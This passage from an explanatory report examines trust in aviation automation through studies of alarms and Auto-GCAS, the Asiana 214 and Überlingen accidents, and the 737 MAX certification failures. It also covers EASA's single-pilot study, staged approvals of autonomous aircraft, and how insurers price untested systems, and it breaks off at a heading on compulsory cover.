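A remote pilot whose traffic alarm keeps sounding for nothing is likely to respond to it more slowly (lower compliance), and one whose alarm has missed an aircraft is likely to look at the traffic display more often (lower reliance). Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested the effects of false alarms and misses in 2007 with 32 students, who steered a simulated vehicle while monitoring a system with the help of an alarm. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, while false alarms affected both compliance and reliance and harmed overall performance more.

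False alarms perhaps damage trust more than misses do, because people notice every false alarm but may not notice a miss. People also take false alarms as a sign that the designers' work was poor in general. But a miss can be the more serious failure in flight, since a missed collision warning can kill people. Designers who silence an alarm to keep pilots' goodwill may cause more such misses.

Distrust can also spread from one device to another, as Kasha Geels-Blair, Stephen Rice and Jeremy Schwark reported in 2013 from a simulated aviation task. In a later study of fighter pilots working with several drones, an unreliable drone added to the pilots' workload but did not lower their opinion of the similar drones beside it, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the result needed replication, but it is encouraging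 for remote supervisors, who may have to distrust one aircraft while still relying on the others.

### A system that fighter pilots resisted

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, levels its wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. It is conventional automation, but pilots must let it override them. The danger of distrusting it is unusually clear, because ground collisions accounted for about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths in F-16 accidents, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*.

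Pilots nevertheless met the project with "fierce resistance", in the words of a 2017 slide presentation, ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). The designers could not ignore them, because pilots can switch the system off. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the designers' three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because a needless pull-up during combat could itself endanger the pilot.

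To find out which interventions pilots would consider needless, the developers asked them to fly toward terrain and pull up at the last moment they found comfortable. Suppose a pilot pulls up 3 seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground, and the aircraft can still escape as late as 1.5 seconds before (both figures are invented). If the system acts at 2 seconds, the aircraft will clear the ground and the pilot will not consider the intervention premature.

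Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it gave no false alarms. They also valued having seen it work, its use of a manoeuvre they had learned themselves, and two arrows on their display that move together as the aircraft nears the point where the system will act. Because the interviews covered past opinions, they cannot show how much each feature contributed. The pilots had also spent far more time with the system than an ordinary squadron pilot would, and the laboratory that developed the system led the study.

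For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots during the first year of a longer study. They concluded that pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS appropriately and kept a healthy scepticism. Pilots tended to blame its faults on hardware, and its activations had not harmed its reputation, which surprised the researchers. An early favourable story appears in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, which mentions a report that the system had saved its first F-16 from hitting the ground in Syria.

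The pilots had some basis for their confidence. Air Combat Command reports that the tests included 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. The 3/T rule, applied to pull-ups instead of hours, gives 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in about 560 pull-ups under the test conditions. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports on an undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014 and can prevent 98% of ground collisions.

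Pilots could still trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who expect the system to always save them will fly more aggressively, and that the two arrows will help them judge how low they can go. Ho and colleagues also found that the arrows could change how pilots fly. But if the system prevents 98% of collisions, pilots would have to get into danger 50 times as often to cancel the benefit. That calculation assumes the system would work equally well in those additional dangerous situations, which is doubtful if pilots start using it in ways nobody tested.

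### How controllers check their tools

*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) reports observations of controllers in two British operations rooms and interviews with some of them. Controllers belong to teams called watches, whose members regularly work the same shifts. They use shortcuts and leave more unsaid when working with an experienced colleague whose habits they know, and this can get aircraft through the airspace faster and with less fuel. They are more formal with a newcomer and state their intentions. They can depend on the newcomer because they trust the newcomer's training and qualifying examinations.

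They treat software in much the same way. One of their tools predicts conflicts between aircraft from the clearances controllers have issued. The prediction can be wrong if a pilot mishears a clearance and climbs to a different altitude. To judge when a tool needs checking, controllers draw on experience, what they learn from each other, and what they know about how it works. If in doubt, they compare its output with another tool's. They are also trained never to base a decision on tools alone.

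In calibration terms, the controllers' trust has high specificity, because they trust a particular tool in a particular situation. The study does not show that this trust is accurate, because Procter and Rouncefield did not compare the controllers' beliefs with the tools' error rates. Their short paper also omits the number of people they observed. Their work was part of a project on AI for air traffic control whose partners include NATS, which provides most of Britain's air traffic control.

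Procter and Rouncefield consider two roles for AI agents in air traffic control. An agent might control the aircraft while a person supervises, or it might make recommendations to a person who keeps control. Supervising could erode the skills that controllers need to notice an agent's mistakes. British controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified, and it is unclear how far supervising an agent should count towards those hours. Controllers may also find it harder to get to know an agent than a colleague, since a software update could suddenly change how it behaves.

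### What pilots say about AI

Miller, Holley and colleagues surveyed 220 pilots online for *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (2025). About three quarters were airline captains or first officers, and most of the others whose jobs the paper lists were flight instructors.

| Question | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI to assist with pilot tasks | 52 | 29 | 19 |
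| Confident that AI can make accurate and timely decisions | 35 | 39 | 27 |
| Confident that AI is safe and reliable | 33 | 39 | 29 |
| Would trust AI to prevent a mistake without the pilot's intervention | 25 | 39 | 36 |
| Would trust an AI decision as much as a human one | 17 | 36 | 47 |
| Important to be able to override AI and stay involved | 93 | 6 | 1 |

The share of pilots who believe AI can make accurate and timely decisions is about half the 73% given in the paper's text, which counts neutral answers as agreement.

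More pilots accept AI as an assistant than as a replacement for their own judgement, which makes sense if they expect to catch its mistakes. But the survey asked about AI in general, and its introduction gave ground-proximity warning systems as an example, which engineers normally regard as conventional automation. One pilot may therefore have been thinking of a terrain warning and another of a chatbot. Only 61% said they saw a clear distinction between automation and AI. The results describe attitudes to the term "AI", so they cannot show whether pilots trust any particular system too much or too little.

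Ozyurek's *Collegiate Pilots' Willingness to Pilot an Aircraft in UAS Integrated Airspace* (2026) found that student pilots were about equally willing to fly near remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft (p = 0.33). The 52 students who answered every question imagined flying a small Cessna in clear weather while uncrewed aircraft of one kind or the other operated in separate airspace.

The result does not mean that the students were indifferent to autonomy, because the uncrewed aircraft were in separate airspace and the students had little reason to care who controlled them. They also all read the remotely piloted version first, which may have influenced their second answer.

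The comparison between levels of pilot qualification was weaker still. One group had 25 students and another had one. Ozyurek estimates the statistical power of this comparison at 0.30 to 0.40 for a medium-sized difference, so the study would miss a real difference of that size 60% to 70% of the time. Ozyurek calls the results inconclusive and recommends at least 85 participants per group. The paper also suggests that young pilots accept automation more readily because they grew up with it, but Ozyurek acknowledges that this is speculation.

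### Two accidents

On 6 July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, was approaching San Francisco in good weather. The radio signal that guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, so the crew made a visual approach. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) 2014 report, the aircraft was too high, and the pilot chose an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally controls the engines to maintain speed, into HOLD, a mode that left the levers where they were.

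The pilot believed the autothrottle would still maintain the speed. It did not, and nobody in the cockpit noticed in time that the aircraft was slowing far below its target of 137 knots. The crew began a go-around below 100 feet, but the aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

The NTSB named reliance on automation as one likely reason for the poor monitoring, alongside expectation, workload and fatigue. It also criticised the complexity of the system and how Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described it. The autothrottle worked as designed, so the pilot's mistake was a lack of resolution. He expected the same protection in a mode that did not provide it.

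The opposite error contributed to the collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a cargo Boeing 757 with two pilots were approaching each other at night at the same altitude. Both had TCAS, a conventional system that detects nearby aircraft and tells crews how to avoid them. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) described the last minute in its 2004 report.

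A Swiss controller covering two workstations alone noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, unaware of the TCAS instructions, repeated his own. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the first instruction to climb, and all 71 people aboard died.

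TCAS would have separated the aircraft if both crews had obeyed it. That makes this a case of disuse, but the Tupolev's crew did not necessarily think TCAS was unreliable. They had to choose between TCAS and a controller with authority over them, and the BFU found that the international rules and manuals for this situation were incomplete and partly contradictory. Trust in the controller, obedience to him or uncertainty about the rules could each have led them to descend.

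Investigators can use recorders to establish what a crew did and said, and manuals and training records to establish what the crew had learned. Flight recorders do not measure trust, however. Survivors can explain what they expected, as the Asiana pilots did, although their memories may be faulty and their careers are at stake. One question in the ASASI presentation is why there was "reluctance to use automation" in connection with an army helicopter crash that killed 11 people, but reluctance is only one possible reason for not using it.

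Accident reports also leave out the flights that ended well. Many other crews may have watched their airspeed as little as Asiana's did and landed safely because the autothrottle was in a different mode. The reports therefore cannot show how common over-trust is, or whether it causes more accidents than under-trust. They are more useful for showing how a mismatch between trust and trustworthiness arises, and both reports traced part of that mismatch to what organisations had told their crews.

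### An emergency landing by Autoland

Garmin Autoland is a system for light aircraft that chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops the engines when the pilot cannot fly. It is conventional automation, and the FAA first certified it in 2020. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. On 20 December 2025 it landed a twin-engine King Air near Denver, with two pilots and no passengers aboard. Garmin called this the system's first complete use in a real emergency.

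The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the aircraft had suddenly lost cabin pressure and that the pilots had put on oxygen masks. Autoland started automatically when the air in the cabin became too thin. The pilots could have switched it off, but they chose to leave it on and monitor it because of icing, the mountains and the possibility that lack of oxygen had impaired them.

The threshold model alone does not explain this choice well, because the added risk of an emergency should have made the pilots more inclined to take over. But they also had reason to doubt their own ability to fly, so Autoland only had to be better than two possibly impaired pilots. A healthy crew with the same confidence in Autoland might reasonably have landed by hand.

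The account comes from the operator, and one landing is little evidence of what other crews would do. Air traffic control heard an automated message that the pilot was incapacitated, so controllers could not tell from the radio that both pilots were conscious and had decided to rely on the system.

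## How regulators decide what to trust

A regulator decides whether to trust a system like Autoland years before pilots have to, on behalf of everyone who will use it. The King Air's pilots had minutes to decide whether to leave Autoland in control, and they could watch it fly. The regulator works mostly from documents the manufacturer wrote, so it has to judge the manufacturer as well as the system.

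### From application to certificate

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations, and calls it a legal rather than a scientific assessment. A type certificate therefore states that a design meets the applicable rules. It does not give a failure rate, although calculated failure rates are part of the evidence.

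The manufacturer and the regulator first agree which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show compliance. The manufacturer then produces analyses and test results, and somebody checks each one against the rules. The regulator issues the certificate with limits on how crews may use the aircraft. If a problem appears in service, the regulator can order a change or ground the fleet.

The people who check a manufacturer's work are often its own employees. Under an American scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a company make some findings on the FAA's behalf. At Boeing, the authorised representatives who do this are Boeing employees. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other authorities, most aviation authorities delegate work to industry because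 this gives them a larger pool of experts. Delegation also makes them depend on people they cannot fully supervise, which is what trust means for an organisation.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of the previous generation and sit in a different position. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS was conventional automation, and it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

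The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave a false reading, and MCAS began to push the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use the switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but did not mention the switches. The next day, a different crew was flying the aircraft when MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed after six minutes, killing all 157 people aboard.

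### What Boeing assumed and the FAA did not learn

In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls. FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. An assumption like this can determine how severe engineers judge a failure to be. A false activation is a nuisance if pilots always correct it within four seconds, but it can destroy the aircraft if they don't. On a large airliner, a failure rated catastrophic has to be 10,000 times rarer than one rated major.

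Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The rules did not require Boeing to tell the FAA. The House committee documented other cases in which information Boeing had did not reach the FAA.

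| What people at Boeing knew | Since | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond | November 2012 | Nothing, so far as the committee could find |
| The redesigned MCAS could move the stabiliser further at low speed | March 2016 | The officials who approved removing MCAS from the crew manual learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash |
| A representative was worried about false sensor readings and repeated activation | June 2016 | The representative did not pass these concerns on |
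| A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft | August 2017 | Boeing disclosed it after the Lion Air crash |

Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the manual hours after its managers approved the redesign, though the committee could not establish whether the company coordinated the two steps. After the redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

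Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order, so the discount would have cost at least $200 million. According to a summary of a 2013 meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. An authorised representative agreed to present it as an addition to an existing system.

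By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification to Boeing, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review does not consider a high share unsafe if the authority stays engaged, but it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing was short of resources, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key parts of the aircraft. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure".

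At other times the FAA did have the information, but its managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing. The House committee describes one such case, over lightning protection on the Boeing 787, in which better disclosure would not have helped.

Yet the US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. The House committee considers two crashes of a compliant aircraft clear evidence that the regulatory system is fundamentally flawed. The more measured Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that the system had helped to produce a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, but it agrees that compliance does not ensure safety, because rules cannot anticipate every way complex systems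 may interact.

### After the first crash

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual be changed to tell crews what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself. The order did not name MCAS; the FAA had deleted a mention of it from a draft. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people.

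This was far above the limit for catastrophic failures. At that limit, 5,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year (assumed figures) would have 15 such crashes in 1,000 years.

The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. If 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, the chance of at least one in any three months would be about 12%, and lower while the fleet was small. That is a very high risk for an airliner, though someone who expected a quick repair might have thought it tolerable. The second crash came three months after the estimate. The FAA had said that it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft, and it grounded them only on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. According to HSToday, the inspector general later found that the FAA's steps after the accidents were in line with its process for assessing such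 risks, so the agency had again largely followed its procedures.

### Trust in the system and trust in the company

Some people at Boeing over-trusted MCAS itself. In 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that "the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabiliser far out of position. The colleague judged this unimportant, but it happened in the accidents two years later.

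Before the first crash, the FAA's main error was relying too heavily on Boeing to tell it what mattered. Officials who did not know that MCAS had been redesigned could hardly have trusted the new version too much. After the crash they knew about MCAS, but they overestimated how well pilots could cope with it by following the procedure in the manual.

The FAA may have depended on Boeing partly out of necessity rather than trust. An office with too few experienced engineers has to accept many of a manufacturer's findings whether or not it trusts the manufacturer, much as a remote pilot has to let a Caravan land when it is short of fuel.

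The two kinds of over-trust need different remedies. Adding a second sensor makes MCAS safer but doesn't stop a manufacturer from playing down the next system. Stricter disclosure rules would have given the FAA the ten-second result, but a company cannot disclose what it has not noticed. The chief project engineer of the 737 MAX told the House committee's staff that he had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds. The faulty sensor warning involved failures of both competence and honesty. Boeing missed the fault when it tested the software in 2015. After finding it two years later, Boeing kept quiet about it, planned a repair for 2020 and continued delivering the aircraft.

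### What changed

Insurance Journal (2020) reported that Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it would not operate repeatedly. The new version also compares the two sensors. The FAA asked an independent board to evaluate the redesign and allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020.

Congress also passed bipartisan legislation after the House investigation, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021). The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them. The inspector general's office lists two as still open. One is to update the Changed Product Rule, which allows a new version of an old aircraft to meet some older requirements. The 737 MAX had to meet rules dating from 1967 onwards. The Joint Authorities Technical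 Review found that this process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address how they combined.

There is some evidence that the relationship between the FAA and Boeing had not changed enough. The Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests during the 737 MAX's recertification. Those tests measured how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure, and earlier assumptions about that reaction time had already proved wrong.

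### The cost of refusing

After such a case, a regulator has good reason to be strict, but strictness can also cost lives. Suppose, with invented figures, that an automatic landing system will prevent three fatal accidents a year if it is sound and cause ten additional ones a year if it has a hidden fault. A year of further testing would reveal the fault, and so would a year in service. If p is the probability of a fault, approving the system now is better on average when

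3(1 − p) > 10p,

which holds when p is below about 23%. If p is 10%, waiting a year costs 1.7 accidents on average. But if the public blames regulators for crashes of approved aircraft and not for accidents that an unapproved system would have prevented, they will be inclined to wait even then.

Rules can also discourage improvements. In 2013 a Boeing engineer suggested giving the 737 MAX a synthetic airspeed indicator, which computes speed separately as a check on the measured speed. Managers rejected it because of the cost and because it might have led to a requirement for simulator training. A rule meant to ensure pilots were competent therefore helped block a safety feature, although the Southwest contract had made that rule unusually expensive for Boeing.

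Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) point out in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* that certification also relies heavily on a human pilot, even a remote one, to handle situations that testing did not cover. They argue that autonomy will not deliver its advantages while approval depends on this pilot. For example, a regulator could not approve a system to act alone in an emergency, even if it performed better without a person. The 737 MAX shows that assuming a human can step in is not always cautious.

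### EASA's study of smaller crews

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed two ways to reduce the number of pilots in an airliner. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies during the cruise while the other sleeps. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies alone for the whole flight. According to EASA, the manufacturers argued that existing automation, with new procedures and training, could support the first and potentially lead to the second. The agency commissioned a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study whether either would be as safe as flying with two pilots.

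In June 2025, EASA's study of single-pilot operations found that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpit designs, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), which quotes the report. The study reached the same conclusion about having one pilot fly the cruise phase alone. The risks it identified included fatigue, pilot incapacitation, and the loss of a colleague who can catch mistakes, according to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that before EASA reconsiders, it wants cockpits to have autonomous backups and systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats.

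The study found that nobody could yet show smaller crews to be equally safe, which was the condition for permission. It did not show that they would be less safe. The European Cockpit Association told FLYER that the finding "could not be clearer". In a paper for ICAO, IFALPA went further and doubted that the new risks could ever be reduced to a tolerable level. That is a prediction about future technology, whereas the study's conclusion was about what can "currently" be demonstrated. A more cautious statement from pilots, in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, calls the result "not a final verdict".

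Manufacturers could treat the same result as a list of equipment to develop. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) described EASA's decision as a temporary pause and predicted that Airbus would continue its research. Both sides have a financial interest, since pilots' jobs depend on crew size and manufacturers could sell aircraft that are cheaper to operate.

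A wrong refusal would mainly cost money here. EASA mentions possible gains in safety as well as efficiency, but manufacturers can install better automation in a cockpit that still has two pilots. A wrong approval could kill people, so it is reasonable to make manufacturers prove their case. The argument for strictness is weaker for a landing system in a small aircraft that has only one pilot, because refusing it would leave that pilot without its help.

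### Approval in stages

Regulators can also approve aircraft in stages. In July 2026 the FAA and the US Department of Transportation began trials in which companies fly new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis and autonomous cargo drones, before the aircraft are certified. The programme will cover 26 states and last at least three years (Daleo, 2026, *DOT's 26-State Electric and Autonomous Aircraft Trials Officially Begin*). On the first flights, a Beta Technologies electric aircraft delivered manufactured organs in Maryland and Virginia. Reliable Robotics' October flight at Albuquerque was also part of the programme.

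Such trials limit how many people a hidden fault can harm, and the FAA can use the data to write later rules. They provide much less evidence about rare failures, because even tens of thousands of failure-free hours are too few to assess them. Combining the hours flown by different designs would not solve this, because each design may have different faults. After three years of regular flights, companies and states may also have invested so much that the FAA finds it harder to refuse a certificate.

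New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority is reviewing, in stages, the evidence for a system from the American company Merlin that is meant to fly an aircraft from take-off to touchdown. In 2023 the authority accepted Merlin's plans for developing the software. According to Ryan (2026), in *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*, by August 2026 it had completed the third stage, in which it examined whether Merlin had tested two components against their requirements. One component directs the flight path. The other uses machine learning to interpret spoken instructions from air traffic control and can turn them into commands for the first.

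Merlin says it has also agreed with the authority on what evidence it must supply for the machine-learning functions. It still has to supply that evidence, and the system is not yet certified. The early agreement reduces the risk that Merlin will spend years on tests that the authority then rejects. The FAA is taking part in the review so that it can consider approving the system in the United States. It will therefore rely on New Zealand's judgement as well as Merlin's work.

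In Britain, Commodore Neil Mathieson, head of regulation and certification at the Military Aviation Authority, told a conference in October 2026 that his organisation had always found "a route to yes" for uncrewed systems. The authority regulates military aircraft, so his remark does not describe civil policy. Allison (2026) also reports in *We have always found a route to yes, says air regulator* that only one of about 180 British military uncrewed systems has a certificate. Most of the others are below the threshold for needing one, which depends on their size, speed, complexity and task.

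Mathieson said that large uncrewed aircraft sharing airspace with airliners might have to meet the same standard as crewed ones. Approval can therefore take a long time and come with strict limits. To judge whether the authority places its trust well, one would need to know how many applicants gave up during the process, what limits it imposed on the rest, and how safely they then flew.

### What a certificate does for trust

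In 2014 the US National Research Council concluded that verification, validation and certification are "necessary but not sufficient to engender stakeholder trust" in advanced systems that adapt or do not always respond the same way. Lyons and colleagues, who quote this finding, add that designers, testers, certifiers and users need different evidence. A certifier needs an argument that the system will behave as intended throughout its approved use, while a pilot needs to know what the system is doing now and how to stop it. For example, the 737 MAX was certified even though its crew manual did not explain MCAS.

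Calling a certificate literally "necessary" is too strong, since British forces depend on many uncrewed systems without one. The claim is more plausible for passenger aircraft, because passengers can do little to check the design themselves.

The Council was writing about what makes people trust a system, not whether they should. Airlines bought the 737 MAX and passengers boarded it after the FAA certified it, so for many of them the certificate and Boeing's name were evidently enough. Their trust was reasonable given what they could know, but the aircraft was not trustworthy.

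A certificate also does not specify who makes a decision when several parties could. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) gives the example of an air taxi that meets a thunderstorm while its communications are failing and another aircraft is entering its path. The onboard AI, the remote operator and the controller might each be competent to choose a new route, but somebody has to decide beforehand which of them may do so. The rules in force at the time of the Überlingen collision did not make this clear.

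## How airlines and insurers put a price on trust

A certified system still needs a buyer, and in most places the buyer needs an insurer. Both risk money on their judgement of the system, which people answering a questionnaire do not. But orders and premiums also depend on factors unrelated to how well the system works, so they are imperfect measures of trust.

### From a belief to a policy

An insurer starts by estimating how often accidents will happen and what each will cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that Caravans have one serious accident per 100,000 flight hours, that an accident costs $6 million in damage and claims, and that one aircraft flies 1,000 hours a year. The expected loss is $60,000 a year. The insurer adds its expenses, a profit and a charge for uncertainty to set the premium. It can also change the policy's other terms.

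| Term | What it is | What an insurer with doubts about a landing system might do |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | The price of the cover | Charge $90,000 a year instead of $75,000 |
| Limit | The most it will pay for one accident | Offer $10 million of cover instead of $50 million |
| Deductible | The part of each loss that the airline pays itself | Raise it from $25,000 to $250,000 |
| Exclusion | A kind of loss it will not pay for | Exclude damage to the aircraft in landings on snow |
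| Refusal | No cover at all | Wait until the FAA certifies the system |

An airline pays the same annual premium whether its aircraft land in calm air or in gusts, so the premium doesn't show how much the insurer trusts the autonomous system in each condition. An exclusion can be much more specific. An insurer that charges the ordinary premium but excludes flights in snow trusts the system in some conditions and not in others, as a well-informed pilot might.

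Underwriters, who set the terms for insuring a risk, pay close attention to the pilot's experience when they insure ordinary small aircraft. According to Insurance Business' *How drones, cyber risk, and capacity shortfalls are reshaping aviation insurance*, they now have to go back to the manufacturers to examine software, calibration and fail-safes, particularly for electric aircraft. They can also ask whether the system is certified, how many accidents the operator has had, and how many aircraft each remote supervisor oversees. To estimate the accident rate, they need figures from comparable aircraft.

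### The credibility formula

Actuaries have a standard way to combine a customer's short record with the longer record of similar customers:

estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × class rate, with Z = n/(n + k).

Here n is the amount of experience, such as hours flown, and k is the amount at which the customer's own record counts as much as the class rate. Z, the credibility of the record, lies between 0 and 1.

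If a landing system has flown 20,000 hours without a loss and k is 180,000 hours, Z is 20,000/200,000, or 0.1. With a class rate of 1 accident per 100,000 hours, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 per 100,000 hours. The expected loss falls by only 10%, from $60,000 to $54,000 a year. Six Caravans each flying two hours a day would need over four and a half years to log those 20,000 hours. Joby's 800 hours would lower the expected loss by less than half a percent.

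A single accident in the same 20,000 hours would have changed the estimate more. The system's own rate would be 5 per 100,000 hours, and the estimate would be 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, or 40% above the class rate. This difference is fair to new systems because a system with the class rate has an 82% chance of flying 20,000 hours without an accident, so a clean record is weak evidence that a system is better than average.

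The value of k depends on how much the members of the class differ. In the version the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann published in 1967, k for accident counts is the average rate divided by the variance of the true rates. With an average of 1 per 100,000 hours, a k of 180,000 means the true rates have a standard deviation of about 0.75 per 100,000 hours. If the standard deviation were twice as large, k would be 45,000 and Z would be 0.31. An insurer that expects new systems to differ widely in quality should therefore give each one's own record more weight.

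The class an insurer chooses often matters more than the aircraft's record. Rough Notes, an insurance magazine, reports that new air mobility aircraft lack historical loss data and that data on helicopters and aeroplanes are of limited use for them. If an insurer groups the automatic Caravan with crewed Caravans, the estimate is 0.9. If it groups the aircraft with large drones that have 5 accidents per 100,000 hours (another invented rate), the estimate is 4.5. The expected loss is then five times as high, although the evidence about the system itself has not changed.

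### Why thin evidence costs money

Two systems with the same expected accident rate can warrant different premiums. Suppose an insurer knows from long experience that one system has 1 accident per 100,000 hours. For a new system, the insurer estimates an 80% chance that the rate is 0.5 and a 20% chance that it is 3, so the expected rate is also 1.

If the insurer covers 100 aircraft of either type, each flying 1,000 hours a year, it expects one accident a year. With the established type, good and bad years tend to even out. With the new type, there is a 20% chance that the insurer faces three accidents a year, costing $18 million, until it raises the price or stops offering cover. Insuring more aircraft of the new type doesn't spread this risk, because they all run the same software. The insurer therefore has to hold more money in reserve and will charge for it. A high premium may reflect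 limited evidence, even if the insurer thinks the new system is probably better than the established type.

The Chartered Insurance Institute's *Challenge of insuring automated flights uncovered* (2021) summarises a report by Suzanne Bazire, an insurance broker and trained commercial pilot. The report concludes that aircraft would be safer without pilots. It also says that underwriters would need extensive operational and security details before airlines could get the necessary cover.

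Shared software is also a security problem, since someone who can hack one aircraft may be able to hack the whole fleet. In *Shaping Aviation Insurance for Emerging Aerospace Risks*, a talk at an ICAO meeting, Kuesters (2026) quoted a 2017 warning from the British insurance regulator that insurers lacked clear strategies for managing cyber risk.

### What cover exists

Insurers have changed their minds about uncrewed aircraft before. General liability insurers normally excluded claims arising from any aircraft until businesses began using drones and asking for cover, according to Insurance Journal's *General Liability Underwriters to Play Vital Role in Drone Insurance* (2018).

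In July 2025 the International Underwriting Association (IUA), which represents insurers in the London market, responded to a British review of the law on autonomous flight. CIR Magazine's *IUA pushes for legal clarity on autonomous flight risks* reports the IUA as saying that insurers were already beginning to offer cover for uncrewed systems. Insurers were still preparing cover for air taxis and drone deliveries, according to Insurance Times. The IUA also asked for thorough certification (Mixides, 2025), having asked in 2024 for access to data so that underwriters could analyse the risks (CIR Magazine). It warned that early accidents could deter insurers from the market.

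Chris Proudlove, an underwriter at the insurer Global Aerospace, told the law firm Reed Smith that existing policy forms were adequate for electric air taxis for now, though remote piloting might require changes.

These statements come from people who sell insurance and want clearer law, and they describe the market in general terms. There is little public evidence about prices because insurers seldom publish the terms they offer a particular operator. The British Department for Transport's *Insurance for Unmanned Aircraft* (2022) assessed new insurance rules for drones but did not quantify their cost to business. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether insurers charge more for a remotely supervised Caravan than for one with a pilot aboard.

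### Compulsory cover

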